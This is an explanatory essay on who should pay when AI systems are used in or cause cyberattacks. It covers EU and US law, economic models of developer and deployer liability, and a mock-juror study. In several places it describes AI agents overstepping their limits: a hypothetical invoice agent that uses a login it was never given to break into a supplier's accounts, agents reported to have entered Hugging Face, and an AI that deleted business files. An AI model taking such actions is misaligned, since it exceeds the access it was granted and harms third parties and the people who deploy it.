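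The attacker's crime is not a complete defence, because a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble mentions a third party who exploits a security flaw in the product itself, which is different from a criminal using a sound product as a weapon. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A developer could argue that using a model to hack a hospital falls well outside this limit.

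Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive, so a hacked company cannot claim. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own.

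The billing company therefore has no claim under the directive for its ransom, its lost income or its encrypted database. Patients whose records the criminal copied cannot claim for the breach of privacy alone. A patient whose health suffered because the attack delayed an operation might have a claim, if a court accepted that the model was defective and had caused the delay. Someone who has legally taken over the patient's claim, such as an insurer, can bring it instead. The directive leaves other national liability rules in place, so a hacked European company would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract under a member state's law.

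## The case for charging deployers and users

A business that deploys an AI agent can be negligent too. The developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows what task, passwords and supervision the business has given the agent, so many people think the business should pay when those choices lead to harm.

### What a deployer controls

In a hypothetical case, a freight company uses an AI agent to match its invoices against its suppliers' records. The agent needs three logins, but the company connects it to a password store holding forty, including one that a supplier's employee once shared by email. When an invoice doesn't match, the agent, without being told to, uses that login to enter the supplier's accounting system and look for the original.

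The freight company could have removed the spare logins in an afternoon, or made the agent ask a clerk before entering anyone else's system. The developer would have found it much harder to prevent this break-in, because another customer may use an agent to do the same thing with the supplier's permission, and the developer can't see which customers have permission. On Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the freight company was better placed to weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it.

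But the freight company probably knew less than the developer about what an agent does when it gets stuck. OpenAI did not expect its own agents to break into Hugging Face, and a freight company can hardly be expected to know more about them than OpenAI does. The developer could also train the model to stop and ask when it finds a login it wasn't given for the task, which would protect every customer's suppliers. If the developer had advertised that its agents always did this, the freight company would have a good argument that relying on the claim was reasonable.

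### Motors, securities and hacking

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a general argument for this side in 2024, when he opposed a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than the technology.

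The motor comparison suits open-weight models well, because their developers, like motor makers, can't see how the product is used once someone else has it. It suits hosted models less well, because their developers are more like a company that rents out motors and can see how each one is used. Ng's rule also works only when the application's maker can pay. A firm that sells an invoice-matching agent can, but in the hospital-billing attack the application was the attack itself, and its maker was the criminal. Leaving liability with him would in practice leave the billing company, the hospitals and the patients to bear the loss.

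The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more detailed argument when it criticised the FAIRR Act. This Senate bill would make AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Cato argued that a broker using a general-purpose model could prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer, because brokers have compliance teams. It thought the same was probably true of an amateur investor, who needs legal advice about one known activity, while the developer would have to guard against every possible violation.

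The broker only partly resembles the freight company. Securities firms have compliance teams largely because regulators expect them to, and most businesses that deploy agents have nothing similar. If the law made deployers liable, they would have to build some of that expertise. A small firm might find it cheaper to buy an agent with tight limits already in place.

The argument about the amateur investor doesn't carry over to criminals because it assumes a user who would obey the law if he understood it, and ransomware gangs already understand it. When the user is a criminal, the useful comparison is between the developer and the target. The developer's task is also narrower than in Cato's example, since it would have to anticipate a more limited set of technical activities, such as writing attack code, rather than every kind of securities violation. The developer would still have trouble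 telling criminals from security testers.

Cato also warned that victims and regulators would pursue AI companies because they are rich, so the companies would regularly pay for what their users had done. This is almost certain to happen with hacking, because the user can seldom pay. Cato treats that as a reason to spare the developer, but someone has to bear the loss, and victims such as patients whose records were stolen did even less to cause it. Cato's objection is strongest when the developer took every reasonable precaution, and much weaker when it left out a cheap one. Cato also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for their systems' output. Cato gave no estimate of the losses, which would depend heavily on how many attacks courts could trace to a particular model.

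### Careful, careless and criminal users

"Users should pay" means something different for a careful business, a careless one and a criminal.

Liability works best on careless businesses because they can be found, have some money to pay damages, and want to avoid being sued. Suppose the freight company's agent asks to enter outside systems 20 times a week, and a clerk paid $30 an hour takes a minute to consider each request. The approvals cost about $520 a year. If they cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 break-in at a supplier from 0.5% to 0.1%, they prevent an average of $2,000 in losses a year. Like the billing company's login controls, the approvals are worth their cost, but they save the freight company money only if it is liable for the supplier's losses.

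The same reasoning applies to a business that lets thieves steal its login for an AI service. The thieves' requests then appear to come from an honest, established customer, so they pass the developer's identity checks. If the business had to pay for part of the damage, it would have more reason to guard the login.

Under negligence, a careful business owes nothing for harm its AI agents cause. Strict liability would give it a reason to use agents less where they endanger other people, but would also make it pay for model faults it could not have found.

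Damages have very little effect on a judgment-proof criminal. Suppose he hopes for a $1 million ransom, would do $5 million of damage, has a 1% chance of being successfully sued and owns $50,000. The threat of a lawsuit costs him $500 on average, and doubling the award would not change that. Prison is a more serious threat, but the police still have to catch him. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial-security company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login details, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Civil liability probably would not have deterred that attacker.

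If a rule charges users, most of the money will come from honest ones. The rule may be a good one for accidents involving AI agents, but it does little to replace model safeguards or targets' own defences against crime.

### When a professional can check the output

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of a similar problem, in which a professional relies on an AI system. An expert, such as an architect, chooses between a safe design and a risky one. The risky design earns her V more than the safe one, but with probability q it is unsound and does harm H to a third party, where H is greater than V. If it fails, she also loses d, mostly in reputation.

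She asks an AI system whether the risky design is sound. With probability ρ the system is reliable and its answer is correct. Otherwise it has hallucinated, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. Checking the answer costs her k and exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but she can't see whether it has done so.

If she follows a favourable answer without checking, the expected harm to the third party is

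q(1 − ρ)H/2

because the design must be unsound, the system must have hallucinated and the coin must have landed the wrong way. If she checks, and drops the design whenever she finds a hallucination, the expected harm is multiplied by 1 − m.

In one illustration, De Chiara and her colleagues set V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, where the amounts can be read as thousands of dollars. If the architect is liable, their formulas imply that she will reject the risky design when ρ is below about 14%, check favourable answers between 14% and 89%, and trust them without checking when ρ is above 89%. These choices are socially efficient, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it cannot charge the architect for an improvement she cannot see.

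If the developer is liable instead, it has a reason to improve the system. When nobody checks, raising ρ by one percentage point saves the developer an average of $30 in damages each time an architect uses the system. But the architect now never checks, and she accepts every favourable answer, even from a system little better than a coin toss. She does so because the developer will pay the third party, and her own expected loss of reputation is only $1,200, against a gain of $4,000.

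De Chiara and colleagues conclude that charging the expert can be better only if it makes her check and checking is worth its cost. Once the technology is so accurate that checking adds little, it is better to charge the developer, which will then improve it further. The best rule may therefore change as AI systems improve. Better checking can also lead a liable developer to build a less accurate system. If the architect catches 80% of hallucinations, a one-point improvement saves the developer only $6 instead of $30.

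Sharing liability reduces both problems but removes neither. A larger share for the expert gives her more reason to check but gives the developer less reason to improve the system. Another option is to make the expert liable if she didn't check and the developer liable if she did. This gives both of them a reason to take care, but she may carry out pointless checks to escape liability. The court also needs proof that she checked, and sometimes proof of what she found. Such proof might be easier to get with AI agents than with architects, since software can record each request for approval and the answer.

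If the harm fell on the architect herself, she would choose as carefully as if she were liable. If it falls on a third party and nobody is liable, she checks only to protect her reputation, and the developer spends nothing on accuracy. The typical victim in the model is a client, who can complain and take his business elsewhere. Strangers whose computers an agent has entered were never customers, so harming them damages the deployer's reputation less. This makes d smaller and makes it more dangerous to charge only the developer, because the deployer then has almost no reason to supervise its agent.

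The model differs from hacking in other ways. The architect considers one answer at a time, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions in a few days. No human could check each action, so a deployer's best precaution is often to restrict the agent's permissions before it starts, which the model leaves out. The architect also dislikes harming people, whereas a criminal checks an AI's answer to make sure the attack will work.

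De Chiara and colleagues build on a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier about consumers whose products injure other people. If consumers can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has spent on safety, the best rule is to make consumers alone liable, because they will pay extra for a safer product. If they can't pay in full, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay the rest. For example, if a deployer could pay only $100,000 of a $2 million loss, the developer would owe the other $1.9 million. This would give the developer a reason to care who its customers are, though it could also make small businesses unattractive as customers.

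### Passing liability on through prices

A developer that has to pay for accidents can raise its prices. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when the price increase would cancel the effect of liability.

The model has one developer and several competing businesses that pay to use its AI system. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, each business bargains with it over the access fee and chooses its own safety spending, and then the businesses compete for customers. At first, only the businesses bear the cost of accidents. For each unit a business produces, its production and accident costs together come to

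a + b/nᵝ

where n measures the safety training of the system it uses, by the developer and the business combined, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The b term is the part of the cost that more training can reduce, and a is the part that will remain however much anyone spends.

Tsoy then moves some of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer. Access fees rise, but safety spending and profits stay the same. Suppose a business pays $50 a month for an agent and expects to pay another $10 a month in compensation for accidents. If the law makes the developer responsible for $6 of that $10, serving the business costs the developer $6 more and using the agent costs the business $6 less, so the fee rises to $56. The business still pays $60 in total, and the developer still keeps $50. Coase's cattle-raiser likewise kept the same herd whichever man was liable.

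The result depends on the parties being able to bargain. In this version of the model, the developer and the business negotiate the fee and the business's safety spending together, so the developer can insist that its customers take some care. For this case, Tsoy considers only usage-based fees, and assumes that the businesses are alike and that the costs of inadequate safety training are small compared with the market. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that everyone can afford to pay the compensation they owe.

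Tsoy's result seems to contradict that of De Chiara and colleagues, who find that it matters a lot who is liable. Most of the disagreement comes from what the customer can see. In Tsoy's model, businesses know how much the developer has spent on safety before they agree a fee, while the architect in De Chiara and colleagues' model has to guess. De Chiara and colleagues find that if she could see the system's accuracy, making her liable would lead to the best overall outcome, including the right spending by the developer. At present, a freight company has little idea which developer's agent is least likely to misuse a spare login. Independent tests of how often agents exceed their permissions would make it more sensible to charge deployers, because a deployer could then pay more for a safer agent.

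For hacking, the most important condition is that somebody in the supply chain was already paying for the accidents. Victims outside the supply chain now mostly bear their own losses, so making the developer compensate them would add a cost to the chain. Tsoy finds that new liability can either raise or lower safety spending. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages spending on safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves the parties less to gain from safety. If training can prevent most of the harm, safety spending rises. If most of the harm would happen anyway, for example because determined criminals get around every safeguard, liability could shrink the market and reduce safety spending.

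A developer can also pass the cost of crime on to its customers, but the higher price doesn't discourage criminals in particular. If a developer owed $60 million a year for attacks and had 2 million paying customers, it could charge each of them another $30 a year. A bookkeeper would pay the same increase as a ransomware gang, and $30 would hardly deter the gang. The developer would still have a reason to prevent attacks, because a rival that prevented more of them would owe less and could charge less. A developer that gives away an open-weight model can't recover the cost this way, because it charges no access fee.

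Tsoy also finds a reason not to leave all safety work to deployers. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because its work benefits every customer and it collects only part of that value in fees. A minimum standard for the developer's model would raise safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

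### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Roll Call reports that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and that either could face criminal penalties for hacking.

As 葉 summarises the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

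The test for developers is easier to meet than "reckless design" suggests, because "reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are negligence terms. Developers could hardly deny knowing that their models can hack, so most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The test for operators is much harder to meet. The freight company never thought about its spare logins, so it would probably escape liability even though it was careless. As described, the bill would not cover many of the deployers who would respond best to the threat of being sued. It would cover a gang that used an agent to attack a hospital, but such an attack is already illegal.

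The bill could greatly change developers' liability. Victims can already sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for some financial losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but the Act rules out claims over negligent software design. A new right to sue developers under the Act might therefore let hacked companies avoid the economic-loss rule.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the two senators had introduced the bill. It is not law, and it faces resistance from Hawley's own party. At the hearing he held on 30 September, other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives at the White House had signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". A different proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI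 systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary.

English law would reach deployers mainly through ordinary negligence, according to a 2026 draft statement on AI harms from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a business is not automatically liable for what the system does the way it is for an employee's wrongs at work. The victim has to find a person or company that failed to take reasonable care.

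A company may therefore be easier to hold liable for an employee's actions than for an AI agent's. If a clerk at the freight company had entered the supplier's system while matching invoices, the company might have had to pay even if it had trained and supervised her well. If an agent causes the same harm while doing the same job, the supplier has to prove that the company was careless. A business could reduce its legal risk by replacing the clerk with less predictable software. Courts or legislators could remove this difference by holding a deployer responsible for what its agent does within its assigned task, but they would then have to decide whether breaking into a supplier's accounts was part of matching invoices. California already bars deployers from using a related defense, blaming the AI's autonomy.

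Colorado's rule on discrimination by automated systems offers a model for sharing the cost when both companies are at fault. It covers systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, and it divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If a court took the same approach to the supplier's $500,000 loss and put 70% of the fault on the freight company for the spare logins, the company would owe $350,000 and the developer $150,000.

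The rule would have to change to work for crime. A discrimination case usually involves two businesses that a court can identify and that can pay. In a ransomware case, a jury comparing everyone's fault might put 90% on the attacker, 6% on the developer and 4% on the deployer, and the victim would collect only a tenth of its loss. If a legislature told juries to leave the attacker out, the developer would pay 60% and the deployer 40%, so two companies with 10% of the fault between them would pay for the victim's whole loss.

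## The case for charging targeted organisations and software makers

The main reason for making targeted organisations pay for prevention is that their defences work against any intruder, whether the intruder uses a hosted AI model, a downloaded one or no AI at all, whereas a developer's safeguards restrain only the people who use that developer's model. Some of those people can switch to another model.

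The attack on Change Healthcare began with a stolen password. According to the allegations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *In re Change Healthcare* (2025), the criminals found a junior employee's login in a group chat that advertises stolen credentials. The company's remote portal did not ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, although company policy required one. The intruders gave themselves administrator access and spent nine days inside the network before anyone noticed. If the company had followed its policy, an AI agent with the same password would also have needed a second proof of identity.

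The target also knows best what it has to lose. The billing company in the earlier example knows which machine holds patient records, which old files it could delete and how long its hospitals could manage without it. An AI developer could not learn this about every organisation that a criminal might use its model to attack.

A target that expects full compensation has less reason to use this knowledge. In the worked example, strict liability without a defence led the target to drop defences that were well worth their cost. Real targets would rarely go that far, because damages take years to arrive and do not restore a reputation. But a company might still skip a separate set of backups if someone else would pay for the lost month of business.

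### When a breach harms other people

A target that bears only its own losses may still spend too little on security, because a breach also harms its customers and the firms connected to it. Change Healthcare's platform handled more than half of American medical claims. In the same court's ruling on healthcare providers' claims, also *In re Change Healthcare* (2025), the providers alleged that some insurers had exclusive arrangements with the platform, so a clinic had to use it even if it distrusted the security. When UnitedHealth took the platform offline to contain the attack, clinics could not submit claims and pharmacies could not confirm patients' insurance. Insurers later refused some of the claims because they were late.

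The attack also exposed the data of about 192.7 million people, few of whom had chosen to deal with Change Healthcare. Shavell's diners knew little about a restaurant's kitchen, but they could at least choose the restaurant. As the Minnesota court observed, these patients had no control over where their doctors sent their data. UnitedHealth paid a ransom, but this did not reliably protect them, since a second gang claimed to have the data and tried to extort more money. Paying a ransom can also harm others by financing further attacks.

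A simple model shows how far a target's spending might fall short. Suppose its yearly chance of a successful attack is

p = p₀e⁻ᵏʸ

where y is its spending on defences, p₀ is the chance with no spending and k measures how quickly defences reduce the risk. An attack causes a total loss of L, of which the target bears a fraction s. It will keep spending until another dollar saves it only a dollar, which happens when

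p = 1/(ksL)

A target that bore the whole loss, L, would keep buying defences until the risk, p, fell to 1/(kL). A target that bears a quarter of the loss, and still buys some defences, therefore leaves the risk four times too high, whatever the values of k and L.

Suppose every extra $100,000 a year halves the chance of a $20 million attack, starting from 20%. Spending about $479,000 minimises the combined cost of defence and expected losses, and leaves a risk of 0.7%. A target that bears only a quarter of the loss spends $279,000 and leaves a risk of 2.9%. It saves $200,000 but adds about $433,000 to the expected loss, three-quarters of which falls on other people. Network Rail would bear about 7% of the loss from a week's disruption, so if the same formula applied, it would leave the risk about fourteen times as high as it should be. Real defences don't reduce risk this smoothly, but any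 error would still be towards spending too little.

Some defences divert attacks to other organisations instead of preventing them. If a gang is looking for any easy victim, a company that makes itself slightly harder to break into may only send the gang to another company. The first company benefits, but the total harm has not fallen. Charging a target for harm to its customers makes sense when its defences stop attacks or limit the damage, but less sense when they only divert attackers.

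### The duties targets already carry

American law already makes targeted organisations pay for some of the harm that attacks on them cause to outsiders, and Equifax is the clearest case. In March 2017, government experts warned the company and others about a critical flaw in some open-source software for building web applications. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, the alert told them to install a free repaired version immediately. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch the vulnerable systems, but the FTC found that nobody checked whether they had (Carrier Management, 2019). Hackers then stole the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people.

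Equifax's failure to install an available patch would clearly be negligent under Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. The patch was free, so Equifax needed only staff time to test it, install it and check the result. The possible loss was enormous, and nobody outside Equifax could have installed the patch.

The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The agency considers whether a company's security was reasonable and whether the company kept its security promises. In 2019, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and 50 states and territories reached a settlement with Equifax for $575 million to $700 million, including up to $425 million for a fund to help consumers (FTC, 2019).

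The settlement comes to between $4 and $5 for each of 147 million people. More recently, Conduent, a business services firm, agreed to pay $80 million, or about $1.29 per person, over a 2024 incident that affected the healthcare data of 62 million people (Coker, 2026, *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action*). Many of these people may have suffered no fraud, but anyone who spent an hour checking their accounts lost time worth more than that. Settlements of this size probably make targets consider outsiders' losses without making them bear the full amount.

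In the two Minnesota rulings, both from December 2025, the court held that companies have no general duty to safeguard data but must take reasonable care if their own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of exposure. Weak security can be such conduct, so the court let the patients proceed with their negligence claim. It also accepted that time and money spent guarding against identity theft were real harm.

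The providers' claim is more unusual because they lost income rather than personal data. The court thought it foreseeable that weak security could shut the platform down, and allowed their negligence claim too. UnitedHealth did not argue that Minnesota's economic-loss rule, which usually prevents strangers from recovering purely financial losses, barred the claims, so the court did not apply it. A court in another state could still apply such a rule. The providers must rely on ordinary negligence law and their contracts, because the court read federal consumer and health-privacy law as protecting consumers and patients, not the clinics that treat them.

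These rulings decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. The court's minutes for *In re Change Healthcare* (2026) show the parties still holding status conferences in May 2026, more than two years after the attack. Nebraska is also suing UnitedHealth under the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and a judge has allowed the suit to continue, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Court Allows Attorney General Hilgers' Case Against Change Healthcare to Proceed* (2025). Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, reports that two shareholder groups also accuse the company of ignoring the lapses that led to the attack.

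Other targets may owe less, depending on the court. In April 2026, a federal judge in Missouri dismissed a negligence claim against a medical practice over a data breach but let the patients argue that it had broken an implied contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas City Obstetrical Practice Is Stuck With Data Breach Suit* (2026). Three days earlier, another federal judge there let patients sue the hospital group Ascension for negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Ascension Health Patients Advance Suit Over 2024 Data Breach* (2026) reports. A company deciding how much to spend on defences would struggle to predict what it might owe.

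### Fixing a flaw once for every customer

Equifax failed to install a good patch, but customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, installed an official update that contained malicious code. State-backed hackers had compromised SolarWinds' Orion software and used it to enter the systems of many companies and government agencies, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. Customers who updated promptly, as security experts advise, let the hackers in. Some could have limited the damage by watching their networks more closely, but SolarWinds was in a much better position to protect the update.

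The argument for charging software makers applies to ordinary flaws too, because the maker can fix a flaw once for every customer. Fixing it before release is most useful, since many customers will not install a later patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

AI has also made it cheaper to look for flaws. Surnow cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown flaws at five to ten times their earlier rate, and more than 10,000 flaws in a month. If a search costs less and attackers can run similar searches, then under the Hand formula a careful maker must search more. Releasing a program with an undetected obscure flaw may have been reasonable in 2020 but might not be today.

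### Why software makers seldom pay

Software makers usually limit their liability by contract. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", excludes lost profits and caps damages at what the customer paid, often over a single year. If the billing company pays $40,000 a year for remote-access software and a flaw in it causes a $4 million loss, the company can recover at most 1% of that loss under a one-year cap. Courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, with exceptions for some serious wrongdoing.

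Delta Air Lines is testing whether gross negligence can override a contract's limit on liability. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta put its own losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence. The case involves an accident rather than an attack, but it raises the same question of how careless a maker must be before its contract stops protecting it.

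There is a reasonable case for limiting software makers' liability. The same program may protect a café's menu or a hospital's records, and the customer knows which it is. If the maker had to cover every customer's loss in full, the café would pay more for the program to help cover the hospital's losses. One flaw could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once and bankrupt the maker. A limit encourages customers with a lot at stake to buy extra protection.

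But this assumes that customers can judge a program's security and negotiate over it, which small businesses rarely can. The hospitals and patients harmed by a flaw never agreed to the contract, so a licence cannot waive their claims, although the economic-loss rule may still defeat those claims.

The best-known attempt to punish a software maker concerned what the company had told investors about its security, rather than the security itself. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains that a court rejected most of the case in July 2024 and left only a narrow set of fraud claims.

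The SEC dropped those claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that SolarWinds accepted no conditions except giving up possible claims against the government. Even if the SEC had won, the judgment would have been for misleading investors, so the outcome is little guide to whether a hacked customer could recover damages from the maker of insecure software.

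In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Makers that followed recognised practices for secure development would have been protected from liability. The proposal did not become law. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a separate Biden administration plan to make federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development.

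In 2026, Surnow still found no clear precedent on whether software makers are liable. She compares insecure software to unsafe cars and wants the government to decide whether makers must pay. The comparison is limited because carmakers don't face millions of people searching for new ways to make a car's brakes fail. Almost every large program has flaws, so strict liability would make careful makers pay as well as careless ones. A safe harbour would reward makers for taking the precautions on an official list, but they might then ignore dangers the list doesn't cover.

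### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union orders precautions directly. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, covers most connected devices and software sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). This reporting duty applies to products of any age, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

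According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The national response team that receives the report normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

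Such a warning can help organisations that never bought anything from AI companies and would not otherwise know that an AI agent had found the flaw. But a report about an unrepaired flaw would also be very useful to a criminal who stole it, so the response team can delay sharing the report in exceptional circumstances.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess the security of new products and avoid releasing them with known exploitable flaws. They will also have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Companies that are not ready could face consequences including fines, recalls and market bans, according to TechTarget.

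The Act requires software makers to pay for precautions but, like the revised Product Liability Directive, does not give a hacked business a new claim for its losses. This division has some merit, because the maker has to prevent flaws and the customer still has a reason to install patches. But a careful customer still bears the loss when the maker breaks the rules.

### Volunteers who maintain open-source software

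The flaw that Equifax ignored was in free software, and the people who maintained it had already published the repair. Many open-source programs depend on volunteers like these. Making them pay for hacked companies' losses would be a mistake, even if they had been careless. Volunteers who earn nothing from a program could not pay a multimillion-dollar judgment and have no revenue to pay for insurance, so they would have good reason to stop publishing it. If they did, companies would be left with old copies that nobody maintained.

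An attempted attack in 2024 shows how a lack of time and help can leave volunteers' software open to attack. A person using a false name spent about two years gaining the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The newcomer then added a hidden way into machines that used it. A Microsoft engineer happened to notice before the new version had reached most of those machines. A paid colleague might have given the maintainer more time to check the newcomer's work, which the threat of a lawsuit would not have done.

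The Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts such volunteers. It does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and contributing code to someone else's project does not make a person a manufacturer. A company that sells a product containing the software must check the software and tell its maintainers about any flaws it finds. Organisations that support commercially important projects over the long term, such as foundations, are "stewards" with lighter duties. According to TechTarget, stewards must report exploited flaws, though the Act exempts them from fines.

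This arrangement puts the cost on companies that earn money from the program, and it resembles Varian's suggestion that all users share the cost of testing. It works less well when a target builds its own system from free components, because there is no seller to charge and the target has to do the seller's checking as well as its own. AI may worsen the labour shortage in the short run, since a volunteer who receives a hundred accurate reports of flaws still has to repair them.

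### Dividing the loss by fault

Surnow objects that it is unfair to punish an attacked company that took reasonable care when its software provider was at fault. Negligence law avoids part of this unfairness. The Minnesota court accepted that carelessness does not cause every data breach, and it let the Change Healthcare suits continue because the plaintiffs had described specific failings. A careful target should therefore owe its customers nothing in negligence, but it still bears its own losses unless it can recover them from someone else.

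Comparative fault lets a court divide losses between the targeted organisation and the software maker. Suppose an attack costs a medical billing company $6 million and patients $4 million. The company had ignored an alert, and the software maker had left a known flaw unrepaired. A jury puts 40% of the fault on the company and 60% on the maker. If the law allows both the company and the patients to claim for their losses, the company recovers $3.6 million from the maker. The patients did nothing wrong, so they recover their full $4 million, with $1.6 million from the company and $2.4 million from the maker. The company therefore bears $4 million of the combined loss and the maker bears $6 million, in line with their shares of the fault.

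If the company had been careful and only the maker had been at fault, the maker would bear the whole $10 million. Comparative fault answers Surnow's objection in that case, provided that the contract and the economic-loss rule do not block the claims. It does not help a careful target when everyone else was careful too. The target then bears the loss unless the law makes someone else strictly liable or the target has insurance.

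Small differences in the percentages can decide whether a victim recovers anything. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, which a few states still use, the billing company's 40% would have barred its entire claim against the maker. Other states bar a victim whose fault reaches half. In those states, the company would recover $3.06 million of its own loss if the jury assigned it 49% of the fault, but nothing at 50%.

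### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame by giving each of 199 American adults, recruited online, two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, criminals faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business files.

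Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the legal rules for turning fault into money and answered a third time, with a calculator showing how much each party would pay.

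Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one. Three people first divided fault for the manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The AI's share then moved differently for each of them. The last column shows what the victim would recover from a $100,000 loss under ordinary comparative fault if everyone could pay.

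| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes all the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| All three take more in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take more, deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the deployer did not absorb the AI's full share. Nguyen and colleagues count all 71 as blame leaking to the victim or the user, which makes sense only if one thinks the deployer should answer for everything its AI does. The more cautious measure lets everyone's share grow in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide the share of a party that cannot pay. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%) and reached the victim in 13 of those.

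The legal rules had little effect. Among answers from people who had learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 3.9% crossed it, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. Across all four rules combined, final answers were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant had put 50% of the fault on a man who ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. After learning that 50% would leave him with nothing, the participant changed it to 49% and gave almost the same explanation.

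The story about the deleted files is the closest to a cyberattack because the victim had neglected his own defences. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they put 41% of the fault on him on average. A hacked company that had ignored similar advice might also expect a large deduction. Its deduction would perhaps be larger, since Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

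However, the experiment is weak evidence about real hacking trials. None of the stories involved a break-in or a negligent software maker. Participants needed a university degree, and they answered alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case with a jury. All of them learned that the AI could not bear fault, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway.

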